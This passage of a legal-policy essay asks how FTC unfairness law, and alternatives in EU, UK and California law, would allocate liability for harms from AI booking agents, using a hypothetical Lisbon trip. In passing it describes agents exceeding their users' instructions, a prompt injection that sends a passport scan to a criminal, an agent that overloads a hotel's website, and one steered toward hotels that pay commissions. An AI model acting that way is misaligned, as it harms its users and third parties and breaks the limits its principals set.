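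Section 5(n) refers to what an "act or practice" is likely to cause, so the FTC could fairly use the second figure if the practice is offering the agent to everyone. As the provider would point out, any product with enough users is almost certain to cause some injury, which is why the FTC would also have to show that the injuries were substantial and that the benefits didn't outweigh them. Ten thefts of medical records could meet that standard even if ten brief website failures didn't.

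In her *Rytr* dissent, Holyoak wanted at least one example of a false review that had reached consumers. Someone applying that standard to agents would accept the 2026 intrusions as evidence much more readily than a forecast, because they actually happened. But the intrusions show only that this kind of injury can occur, and the FTC would still have to identify who lost what.

### The hotel's lost weekend

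The hotel in outcome (d) probably could not have avoided its loss, though the provider could point out that websites can limit how many searches a visitor makes or block automated visitors altogether. A large airline would have trouble explaining why it had done neither, but a small hotel may rent its booking system from another company and have no control over these settings. Blocking every agent would also turn away guests whose agents behave well, a serious loss for a business with few rooms. The owner also had no particular reason to expect the problem unless it had happened to similar hotels.

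Several users' agents could together cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. Suppose one agent checks 25 arrival dates and six types of room, and repeats all 150 searches every minute, or 2.5 searches per second. A fragile system might fail under that load, but a sturdier one might fail only when 40 users' agents do the same thing at once and send 100 searches per second. None of those users could have known about the other 39. If they all used the same provider, that provider could have seen the combined traffic.

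The FTC would do best to describe the practice as running agents with no limit on how often they search the same website. This focuses the case on the provider's decision and avoids suggesting that the user did something wrong by asking for a cheap week.

The size of the injury is a bigger problem. A hotel with 20 empty rooms at $150 a night loses at most $6,000 over two nights. That would hurt a small business, but the FTC would be unlikely to bring a case for one hotel. If 1,000 hotels suffered the same loss, the total would be $6 million. Even then, the provider could reply that hotels are not consumers and that most of their guests booked a room elsewhere. This is the provider's argument most likely to succeed, and it could defeat the FTC's case even if the FTC showed that the injury was not reasonably avoidable.

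### When the user was careless

A careless user does not make the hotel's loss any more avoidable, because the hotel could not control the user. Carelessness matters to causation instead, and its importance depends on what the user asked for:

| The user's instruction | Who chose the harmful act | What it means for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| "Find me a cheap week in Lisbon in May and book it" | Nobody | The agent went well beyond what the user had in mind, so the provider has little basis for blaming the user |
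| "Check every room every minute until the price falls" | The user chose the searches but probably not the damage | The user contributed, but the provider could have predicted the request and limited the searches |
| "Keep this hotel's website so busy that nobody else can book" | The user | The case resembles *Rytr*, and the provider's responsibility depends largely on what it knew or should have known |

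The second instruction is the difficult one. Most people don't know how many searches a small website can handle, and they refresh pages themselves when waiting for a price to fall. The user may have been thoughtless, but the provider knows how quickly its software works and could apply a limit without asking anyone.

The user would deserve more of the blame if they saw a warning such as "Removing this limit may crash small websites" and removed the limit anyway. The provider could then argue that a person had knowingly chosen the risk, which brings the case closer to *Rytr*. But the provider wrote the warning and supplied the switch, so it could hardly claim that the crash was unforeseeable. The FTC would not pursue the user, since Section 5 is aimed at business practices and the user was only booking a holiday.

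## Weighing benefits and ordering a safer design

A practice that causes an injury nobody could reasonably avoid is still lawful if its benefits outweigh the injury. A booking agent saves most of its users time and some of them money, so its provider can claim many benefits. How many of them count depends on exactly which practice the FTC challenges.

### Two descriptions of the same mistake

If the FTC accused the Lisbon provider of offering an agent that sometimes errs, the provider could count every hour the agent has saved and every cheap fare it has found as benefits. A court would probably decide that a million good trips outweigh a few thousand bad ones. Describing the practice this way also suggests that consumers could avoid the injury by not using the agent.

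The FTC could instead accuse the provider of letting the agent make nonrefundable payments without confirmation. That practice has much smaller benefits. It saves users a few seconds of attention on each booking and occasionally gets them a fare that would have sold out while the agent waited for an answer. The argument that users could have avoided the injury by giving up the agent is also much less convincing, because the provider could have offered the same agent with a confirmation step.

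Ohlhausen (2016), then an FTC commissioner, argues in *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor* that only the benefits of the challenged practice should count against the injuries. She relies mainly on *International Harvester*, where the practice was the company's failure to warn farmers, not its decision to sell the tractors. The Commission therefore weighed the injuries against the cost of an effective warning and left out the tractors' benefits to farmers. Ohlhausen adds that counting the benefits of whole products would favor large companies, because a company with enough popular products could do a great deal of harm without breaking the law, while a small company could break it by doing much less.

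The FTC usually has a stronger case with the narrower description, but it can't keep narrowing the description until only the harm is left. "Buying tickets for the wrong week" has no benefits, but it describes a malfunction, not something the provider decided to do. If that counted as a practice, almost any product failure that cost people enough money would be unfair.

A narrow charge also covers fewer injuries. If a user would have approved the wrong week anyway, the missing confirmation did not cause the loss. An order about nonrefundable payments would not protect the passport scan in outcome (c).

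The provider can also argue that the feature is inseparable from the product. Some people may want an agent because it will buy a cheap fare at three in the morning without waking them. FTC commissioners disagreed over a similar argument in 2014, when the agency settled with Apple over children's purchases.

### Fifteen minutes without a password

According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2014), Apple stored a parent's iTunes password for fifteen minutes after the parent entered it. During that time, a child playing a game could buy virtual items by pressing "Buy". The items generally cost between $0.99 and $99.99 each, and Apple set no limit on the total. At first, entering the password to install a free game opened the fifteen-minute window. From March 2011, Apple asked for the password again at the first purchase inside the game, but entering it opened a new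 window. The password prompt mentioned neither the charges nor the window.

Tens of thousands of customers complained. One parent learned from her credit card company that her daughter had run up $2,600 in charges in the game *Tap Pet Hotel*. Apple kept 30 percent of the revenue, and its stated policy was that all sales were final.

Apple settled without admitting the allegations. It agreed to refund at least $32.5 million within a year and to pay the FTC any shortfall. It also agreed not to bill for these purchases without "express, informed consent". For a single purchase, Apple has to disclose what the user is buying, the price and the account it will charge. If it asks for consent to future purchases, it has to explain which apps the consent covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. The FTC announced that its commissioners had approved the settlement by three votes to one.

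In *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill*, Ramirez and Brill (2014) objected to Apple's silence about the window, not to the window itself. Parents could not protect themselves from something they did not know about, and an explanation in Apple's terms and conditions was not enough. Apple could have solved the problem with "a few words on an existing prompt", so leaving them out had almost no benefit to weigh against millions of dollars in unwanted charges.

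Ramirez and Brill also said they did not expect companies to foresee every problem with a complicated product. They faulted Apple because it added the password prompt in March 2011 and then left it unexplained for more than two and a half years, despite the complaints.

### Wright's dissent and the reply

Commissioner Joshua Wright, an economist, cast the vote against the settlement. In a dissent published with the order, he argued that the FTC had identified some injured customers without properly weighing their losses against the convenience to everyone else. Most people used the fifteen-minute window to buy things they wanted, and more disclosures could make Apple's products less pleasant to use. Even 200,000 complaints would have amounted to four for every million app downloads. Wright also thought most parents could have avoided the charges. He reasoned that a child who hands back a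 tablet and asks for a password is asking for permission, and that parents could turn off in-app purchases in the settings.

Wright then estimated how small a burden on other customers would make a clearer disclosure counterproductive. He assumed that unauthorized purchases totaled $325 million, ten times the minimum refund. That was about 0.08 percent of Apple's device sales, and he used this percentage as the share of customers who would need a refund. He valued the half hour each of them would spend getting one at $11.95. The disclosure breaks even when the time it saves them equals its cost to everyone else:

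0.0008 × $11.95 = 0.9992 × cost to each other customer

The disclosure would do more harm than good if it cost other customers more than about one cent per transaction.

In a speech six months later, *The Economics of Digital Consumer Protection*, Wright (2014) distinguished Apple's case from the tractor case. He argued that a hidden defect can only hurt people, whereas the number and timing of messages on a phone affect how much people enjoy using it. He also warned against turning unfairness into strict liability, which would make a company responsible for unauthorized charges whatever the benefits of its design.

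Ohlhausen, who had voted for the settlement, replied that Wright had greatly understated the share of injured customers by comparing in-app purchases with device sales, since Apple's devices cost hundreds of dollars and most in-app purchases cost far less. The same $325 million was 4.6 percent of App Store sales. With that figure, Wright's formula gives a break-even cost of 58 cents, or about a minute and a half of a customer's time. The order also required the notice only once per device, so the time a customer spent on it could be spread over every later purchase.

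Her estimate is better than Wright's but still rough. It relies on his guess of $325 million, and a share of sales is not the same as a share of customers. Both estimates also assume that every injured customer got a refund and lost only half an hour, though Ramirez and Brill believed many never complained.

The more convincing reply to Wright is that Apple could keep the window. Most of the convenience he wanted to protect came from not having to re-enter a password, and the order still allowed that for customers who had agreed to it. He was right that disclosures can annoy customers, but one per device would annoy them very little.

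His objection is stronger against a rule that agents must ask before every nonrefundable payment. That rule would interrupt every user at each such payment and remove a feature some of them want. The court in *FTC v. Amazon* thought a clear request for permission could be smoother than unpredictable prompts, but it was discussing a choice customers made once.

The FTC could follow *Apple* more closely by alleging that the provider failed to tell users that the agent buys nonrefundable tickets without asking. The provider could fix that with one question during setup. If the FTC wants to require confirmation before each payment, it needs a better estimate of costs and benefits than either side offered in *Apple*.

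### Whether a confirmation step is worth the time

Suppose the Lisbon provider's agent makes a million bookings a year, and 0.5 percent of them are wrong. Each wrong booking costs the user $80 on average, since some users can cancel without losing much. The provider could add a screen before payment that takes ten seconds to read, and users value their time at $18 an hour.

- **Losses without the screen:** 1,000,000 × 0.5% × $80 = $400,000.
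- **Cost of reading it:** ten seconds at $18 an hour is 5 cents, and 1,000,000 × $0.05 = $50,000.
- **Losses it prevents if users catch 60 percent of the errors:** 60% × $400,000 = $240,000.

Errors cost users $400,000 without the screen, but $160,000 of that would be lost even with it. The unfairness test should therefore count $240,000 as the injury from leaving the screen out. The benefit of leaving it out is $50,000 worth of users' attention, plus whatever the provider saves by not building it. For users alone, the screen saves $190,000 more than it costs.

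The result changes if people approve without reading:

| How users respond | Errors caught | Cost of attention | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They read the screen for ten seconds | 60% | $50,000 | $240,000 | $190,000 |
| They spend ten seconds but barely read it | 12.5% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| They spend ten seconds and almost never notice an error | 5% | $50,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
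| They click "approve" within two seconds | 5% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

A ten-second screen is worthwhile only if users catch at least one error in eight. They might not, since only 13.6 percent of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. A wrong date should be much easier to spot, especially if this is the only screen users see.

A useless prompt wastes little time if users click through it at once. Its main danger is that it makes the agent's mistakes look like the users' own choices. If users catch only 5 percent of the errors, 4,750 users will have approved a wrong booking, and the provider will argue that each could have avoided the loss by reading the screen.

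The calculation justifies one confirmation, not one before each of the agent's 150 actions, which would cost users $7.5 million in attention.

Waiting for an answer can also cost users money. The net gain in the first row is only 19 cents per booking. If one user in a hundred missed a fare that was $20 cheaper because the agent was waiting, the average cost would be 20 cents and the screen would no longer be worthwhile. A provider could reduce that cost by letting users approve certain dates and a maximum price in advance.

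The FTC doesn't always need figures this exact. Ohlhausen quotes a Senate report on the bill that became Section 5(n) as saying that a numerical comparison would often be unnecessary and sometimes impossible. But the report said the agency was expected to gather reasonably available evidence. For a booking agent, much of that evidence would be in the provider's own records. The provider could also show the screen to half its users for a month and compare how many bookings went wrong in each group.

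### How specific an order must be

If the FTC wins, it can order the provider to stop the practice. It might prefer a broad order requiring the provider to keep the agent "reasonably safe", which would cover mistakes that nobody has thought of yet. A 2018 Eleventh Circuit decision makes such an order risky.

*Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* concerned LabMD, the medical testing company whose patient file had been available on a file-sharing network. The billing manager had the file-sharing program on her work computer, against company policy. The FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed that the company's poor security was an unfair practice but struck down the order because it was too vague to enforce.

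Tjoflat imagined what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of violating the order by leaving out a safeguard. An expert for the FTC would testify that a reasonable program needs the safeguard, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD would disagree. The order gave a judge no way to choose between them. If the judge required the safeguard, the FTC could keep returning to demand more, until the court was effectively managing the company. Violating an FTC order could cost up to $41,484 a day at the time, so Tjoflat thought companies were entitled to know exactly what an order required.

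The same problem would probably be worse for AI agents, because providers have not agreed on a standard for safe design. The six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared differed even in whether they confined commands to certain files by default. Two experts could easily disagree about what a "reasonably safe" booking agent needs.

Tjoflat also described what might have survived. If the FTC had complained only about the file-sharing program, he wrote, "a narrowly drawn and easily enforceable order might have followed", requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorized software. The FTC therefore has a second reason to describe the practice narrowly, since a specific charge leads naturally to a specific order. It could write one for each of these Lisbon outcomes:

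| Outcome | Probably too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Wrong date | "Take reasonable care with bookings" | "Do not make a nonrefundable payment until the user has approved the dates, price and refund terms" |
| (c) Passport scan | "Protect users from prompt injection" | "Do not send an identity document to a recipient the user has not approved" |
| (d) Overloaded hotel | "Avoid harming other businesses" | "Do not search the same website more than ten times a minute for all users combined" |

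The limit of ten searches is only an example, and the FTC would need evidence to support any number it chose.

Specific orders have their own weaknesses. A provider could obey the first order and still hide the approval screen among forty trivial prompts. The FTC anticipated a similar problem with Apple and barred it from mixing the disclosure with unrelated information. A specific order can also become outdated. Apple's lasts until at least 2034, though Apple can ask for changes if technology changes. Requiring a particular screen might prevent a provider from adopting a better design, and the FTC has already set aside its *Rytr* order partly because it burdened AI innovation. The safest approach is probably to specify what the user must approve and leave the design to the provider, much as Ramirez and Brill did with Apple.

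*LabMD* binds courts in only three states, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national provider could choose the Eleventh Circuit. The decision may still leave room for broader orders. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* notes that the court did not discuss "fencing-in", a long-standing doctrine that lets the FTC prohibit more than the conduct it has proved. The FTC could use fencing-in to extend the first order from flights to other nonrefundable purchases, if the wording stayed clear.

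### Getting users their money back

An order to stop the practice does not repay users who have already lost money. For decades, the FTC could usually seek refunds by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes permanent injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* explains that federal appeals courts agreed that Section 13(b) also allowed refunds, until the Seventh Circuit rejected that reading in 2019.

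A trial court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion over deceptive loans, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) allows a court to stop illegal conduct but not to make a company return the money. Justice Breyer (2021) wrote for the Court that the FTC should go to Congress with its complaints about the other ways of recovering money. In July 2021 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restore the agency's power, but the Senate did not pass it.

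The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route. Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that the agency must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings and then follow the process in Section 19 of the Act. Unless the company broke a specific FTC rule, Section 19 also requires the agency to convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

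That requirement would be hard to meet in outcome (a). The FTC would struggle to call an innocent mistake about dates dishonest, even if the provider should have added a confirmation screen. It would have a better chance in outcome (b), where the provider secretly took commissions from the hotels its agent recommended.

A provider can still agree to refunds in a settlement, as Apple did. But Apple settled seven years before *AMG*, when the FTC could credibly threaten to win the money in court. A provider negotiating over wrong tickets today faces a weaker threat, so it might agree to add the confirmation screen but refuse to repay the Lisbon user's $300.

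## Rules that do not depend on what the user could avoid

Legislatures and legal scholars have other ways to decide who should be responsible for an agent's mistakes. One proposal keeps the words of Section 5(n) but expects less of consumers. Other rules depend on who was best placed to prevent the harm, whether the agent served its user faithfully, or whether the product was safe. Several of these rules determine who compensates an injured person, whereas the FTC uses Section 5 mainly to stop a practice, so a country can have both kinds of rule.

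### Expecting less of consumers

The 1980 policy statement justified the avoidability requirement on the ground that consumers discipline sellers by shopping around. Herrine (2025), in *Unfairness, Reconstructed*, argues that Congress never wrote this reasoning into Section 5(n). He writes that while the reasoning prevailed, regulators assumed people could avoid almost any harm if they had enough information and sellers faced some competition.

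Herrine would keep the requirement because it guards against paternalism. Someone who could easily have avoided a risk and took it anyway may not have minded it, or may have wanted the benefits that came with it. But Herrine treats avoidability as a matter of degree, so a regulator has to decide how much effort people ought to make in a particular market. He would expect very little effort from a gay customer whose local shop employs people who shout slurs, even if every other shop nearby is polite. He might expect more from someone choosing between two complicated products that each have advantages.

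He also interprets the "abusive" practices that Congress defined for consumer finance in 2010 as situations where it is presumptively unreasonable to expect people to protect themselves. One of them, exploiting a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company, could easily arise with a booking agent, although Congress was writing about financial products. On this reading, the Lisbon user would have a strong case over the hidden commissions in outcome (b) and the stolen passport scan in outcome (c). The case over the wrong ticket in outcome (a) would also improve, because people use the agent so they don't have to check. The hotel in outcome (d) would gain little, because it would still have to show that it was a consumer.

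The main objection is that a regulator who decides how careful people ought to be regains much of the discretion that got the FTC into trouble in the 1970s. Section 5(n) restricts the use of public policy, yet Herrine would use public policy to guide all three parts of the test. He thinks this limits regulators, because they must point to interests that other laws already protect. Defenders of the 1980 approach, such as Beales, would reply that respecting people's choices limits regulators more reliably. Herrine acknowledges a legal risk, since federal judges have become more skeptical of new uses of old powers. He also drew heavily on the agencies' work under President Biden, and they have since withdrawn some of it, including the overdraft circular and the *Rytr* order.

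### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

Under a long-standing approach in the economics of law, the party that could have prevented an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Having to pay for accidents gives that party a reason to prevent them. Under this approach, a provider cannot escape the cost just by showing that the user could have avoided the loss, because the provider might have avoided it for less.

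Suppose again that a wrong ticket costs $300 and one Lisbon booking in 100 goes wrong, so the expected loss is $3 per booking. The provider could add software that compares the ticket with the user's calendar for 5 cents per booking. The user could instead spend a minute checking, which costs 30 cents if the user's time is worth $18 an hour. Each check catches 80 percent of the errors that reach it.

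| Who checks | Losses prevented | Cost of checking | Net saving per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's software only | $2.40 | $0.05 | $2.35 |
| User only | $2.40 | $0.30 | $2.10 |
| Both | $2.88 | $0.35 | $2.53 |

With these invented figures, the provider can prevent the loss more cheaply than the user, so it should bear the loss. But if the provider always pays, the user has no reason to check, which wastes 18 cents per booking. If the user always pays and the provider leaves out the software, the waste is 43 cents. By the same principle, a user who could check in five seconds should bear the loss, because the user could then prevent it more cheaply.

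Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, proposes a related rule for AI. He starts from the problem of "many hands", in which developers, providers and users may all contribute to one harm. If courts looked mainly for the party most at fault, companies could blame the agent's autonomy. Agency law could make this worse, because it often ties a person's liability to how much they control their agent. Kolt quotes Oliver's warning that companies "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

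Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Courts could consider who had seen the agent's safety tests, who could change its design, and who had the money and expertise to act. A provider could not escape responsibility by giving up control, because the question is what it could have done. The avoidability test is weaker here because a provider can strengthen its defense by handing control to users through approval prompts, even if few people read them.

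Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, divide responsibility in more detail. Their paper mainly concerns whether websites may block agents that act for their users. They propose protected access for agents that meet a certified standard, along with a table of who would answer for what:

- **The provider** answers for acts outside the user's authorization, unsafe automation under its control, privacy breaches the agent causes, and failure to respect rate limits.
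- **The website** answers for negligence in its own login and interface security, and for blocking certified agents arbitrarily.
- **The user** answers for fraudulent instructions, unlawful misuse and "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations".
- **The certifier** answers for grossly negligent or corrupt reviews.

They would also require separate confirmation for irreversible payments, and would not treat permission to organize travel options as permission to buy them. The provider would therefore probably bear the loss in outcomes (a), (c) and (d). Outcome (b) fits less well, because the table does not mention an agent that favors sellers who pay its provider. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not produce a single liability rule, so the table is a proposal that the model does not establish.

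Courts would have trouble applying either scheme because they would need to know what precautions cost and how well they work, and the provider would hold most of that information. Kolt's interest in who can afford to repair the harm could also lead courts to hold the richest company involved liable, even if a smaller one made the mistake.

### Duties of loyalty and care

If a human adviser secretly took commissions, a client would probably ask whether the adviser had been loyal, not whether the client could have discovered the commissions. In *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo (2026) wants consumer law to allow a test of loyalty too. He traces the lack of one to the 1930s, when Congress strengthened unions to help workers and regulated the brokers and advisers who helped investors, but passed consumer legislation that dealt only with buyers and sellers. As a result, consumer law still holds a company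 that shops for people to no higher standard than a company that sells to them.

Van Loo uses "consumer agent" for any person or software that helps people in a market, including mortgage brokers and AI shopping assistants. He thinks regulators cannot keep up with every trick that makes people pay more, such as fees that appear only at checkout. He also thinks software could protect people from many of these tricks, and he wants the law to stop large companies from blocking consumer agents. But because people may trust an agent too much or be unable to judge its work, he suggests holding some agents to a higher standard, such as a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first).

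A duty of loyalty would apply most directly to outcome (b). The provider would breach it by secretly favoring hotels that paid commissions, and the user would not have to prove that the overcharge was unavoidable. Outcome (a) would depend on a duty of care, because an honest mistake about dates is not disloyal. Kolt borrows this duty from the *Restatement of Agency*, under which human agents must act with "the care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar ...". A travel agent who booked a week that the client's own messages had ruled out would probably fall short of that standard. A provider that let its agent send a passport scan to an unknown address might also fall short.

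Loyalty could make outcome (d) worse, because an agent that serves only its user has every reason to search the hotel's website again. Kolt warns against such "single-minded loyalty" and thinks agents should also consider other people's interests. He also notes that a single company might supply both the buyer's agent and the seller's. In a negotiation over price, that company could not follow a duty to put each side first.

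Kolt writes that if a duty of care demanded more of specialized agents than of general ones, large developers might avoid making specialized agents and leave them to smaller companies whose agents are less safe. A company with a careful AI travel agent, for example, might do better to withdraw it and let people book through its general assistant.

The helpful agents Van Loo describes could also make the avoidability test harder on consumers. If most people had software that compared final prices, a seller could argue that anyone who paid a hidden fee could have avoided it by using an agent. The word "themselves" in Section 5(n) gives consumers a counterargument, because the test concerns what they could do without an agent.

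### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm that defective products cause, usually without proof that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union has extended it to software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The text that the Council of the EU adopted treats AI developers as manufacturers, along with companies that sell a product under their own name. An agent's developer and the company that sells it under its own name could therefore both be liable.

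A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive and its preamble reject or limit many of the arguments a provider would make under Section 5(n):

| The provider's argument | Under Section 5(n) | Under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| "We warned users about this" | A specific warning can defeat the claim | A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe |
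| "The user wasn't paying attention" | Attention can decide whether the injury was avoidable | Foreseeable inattention counts in judging the design, but the user's fault can reduce compensation or rule it out |
| "Nobody could predict what the agent did" | This may help the user on avoidability but the provider on causation | A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for it |
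| "A criminal exploited the agent" | This is not a complete defense after *Wyndham* | This does not reduce liability if the product was defective |
| "The terms exclude liability" | The terms might count as a warning | The exclusion has no effect |

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect once the claimant shows that one is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense would not help much in cases involving prompt injection, which is already well known.

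The directive would not compensate anyone in the four Lisbon outcomes, although on paper it is the most complete alternative to avoidability. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes purely financial loss, such as the wrong ticket and the overcharge. It also excludes privacy infringements, though data protection law may help the user whose passport scan was stolen. The hotel's lost bookings are also a financial loss, and if the hotel is a company it cannot claim at all, because only natural persons can.

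The directive would apply if an agent deleted the only copies of a family's photographs. If the family could restore them free of charge from a backup, there might be no loss to compensate. The directive would not cover the loss of files used for work, so a European professor in the position of William Baude, whose lecture notes an agent deleted, could not get compensation under it even without a backup.

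Other rules may still cover financial losses, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt. In October 2026, lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules. A Green member who supported them said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

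### Treating an agent like an employee

In its March 2026 guidance, the CMA, the UK's consumer regulator, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

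The guidance does not cover consumers' own agents, but one of its examples is similar to the Lisbon provider. In it, a comparison service uses an agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest matching deals. The service should make sure the results fit the request, and should disclose how it ranks them and any links it has with suppliers. A provider that concealed its commissions in outcome (b) would plainly not meet this standard.

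The UK test for an unfair practice also has no separate requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a practice can be unfair if it is misleading, aggressive or below the standard of professional diligence, and is likely to make the average consumer make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. But the law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, so a warning that such a person would have noticed could help a provider.

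This test is also hard to apply to agents. In outcome (a), the user never decided to buy a ticket for May 12, so a lawyer would have to find another decision that the provider influenced, most obviously the decision to use the agent or to let it pay without asking. Comparing the agent to an employee establishes who is responsible for its conduct, but not whether that conduct was unlawful. An employee who books the wrong date by mistake has not necessarily committed an unfair practice, although the customer may have a claim under the contract.

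Employers in many countries must also compensate people whom their employees injure at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes the scholar Lior's argument for applying this kind of strict liability to AI agents. Lior would place much of the liability on manufacturers, but would shift it to hackers after a security breach. That seems fair in outcome (c), but the user may struggle to find the hacker.

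### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars one defense that companies might raise in any of these systems. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed the rule as Assembly Bill 316, written by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

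The law gives nobody a new right to sue. In outcomes (a), (c) and (d), the injured person would still need a claim such as negligence, which requires proof that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the hotel's claim could fail. In outcome (b), the ban would make little difference, because the provider told the agent to favor certain hotels and could hardly say that the agent acted independently.

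The word "used" means that the ban also applies to users. If the hotel sued the Lisbon user for overloading its website, the user could not reply that the agent had decided to search so often. The law would still let the user argue that the overload was unforeseeable or that the provider was more at fault.

A provider can also argue that the harm was unforeseeable because nobody could have predicted what the agent did. This could have the same effect as arguing that the agent acted alone. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) give a good answer in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that the legal test is whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Agents have exceeded their instructions often enough that companies should now expect the risk of unpredictable conduct. Kolt goes further and doubts that liability for agents should depend on foreseeability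 at all.

A California lawsuit may soon test some of these arguments. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after alleged cyberattacks by the company's AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

California's negligence law also differs from Section 5(n) by dividing responsibility when the victim was careless. Under Section 5(n), an injury is either reasonably avoidable or not. Under California law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except "so far as" the injured person's own carelessness caused them. If a court found the Lisbon user 20 percent responsible for a $300 ticket because the user ignored a vague warning, the provider would owe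 $240.

### The four outcomes under each rule

| Rule | (a) Wrong date | (b) Hidden commissions | (c) Passport scan | (d) Overloaded hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5(n) as courts read it now | Depends mainly on whether users could check before payment | Unavoidable if hidden, but the FTC must prove the overcharge | Probably unavoidable without a specific warning | Unavoidable, but the hotel may not be a consumer |
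| Herrine's reading | Better for the user | Strong case | Strong case | Same difficulty |
| Ability to prevent harm | Provider, unless users could check more cheaply | Provider | Provider, if the criminal cannot pay | Provider |
| Loyalty and care | Depends on care | Breach of loyalty | Depends on care | Loyalty to the user may worsen the harm |
| EU product liability | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
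| UK consumer law | Uncertain | Provider must disclose | Mainly a data protection matter | Not a consumer |
| California's AB 316 | No autonomy defense, but the user must prove a claim | Little effect | No autonomy defense, but the user must prove a claim | No autonomy defense for the provider or the user |

### The case for keeping the test

The best argument for the avoidability test is that users often know things the provider does not. The Lisbon user knows which week is free and can spot a wrong date in seconds. A rule that made providers pay for every wrong ticket would give users less reason to check the booking. It would also invite false claims, because someone who changed their mind about the trip could say the agent had chosen the wrong week.

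This argument is stronger against automatic compensation than against a more generous reading of Section 5(n). An FTC order to add a confirmation screen does not pay anyone $300, so users who approved a bad ticket would still lose money and would still have a reason to read the screen.

The test also keeps a useful product from becoming unlawful just because it sometimes fails. Covering every wrong ticket in the example above would cost the provider about $3 per booking. Most travel services could probably raise their prices by that much, but careful users would then be paying for other people's carelessness. Rare and very large losses would be harder to cover. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They have a reason to stress this problem, because they are promoting a legal registry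 for agents as part of the solution. Still, an insurer would struggle to price a risk with so little history. Section 5(n) separately protects useful products by requiring the FTC to weigh their benefits.

Finally, the test is already law, so the FTC can use it against hidden commissions without waiting for Congress. Unlike the EU directive, Section 5(n) also covers financial losses, which are the most likely result of a bad booking.

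The FTC can ask whether a safeguard works for most of the people who use it. Users would still have a reason to be careful, but a provider would not have a complete defense whenever a user was careless, such as by clicking too quickly.
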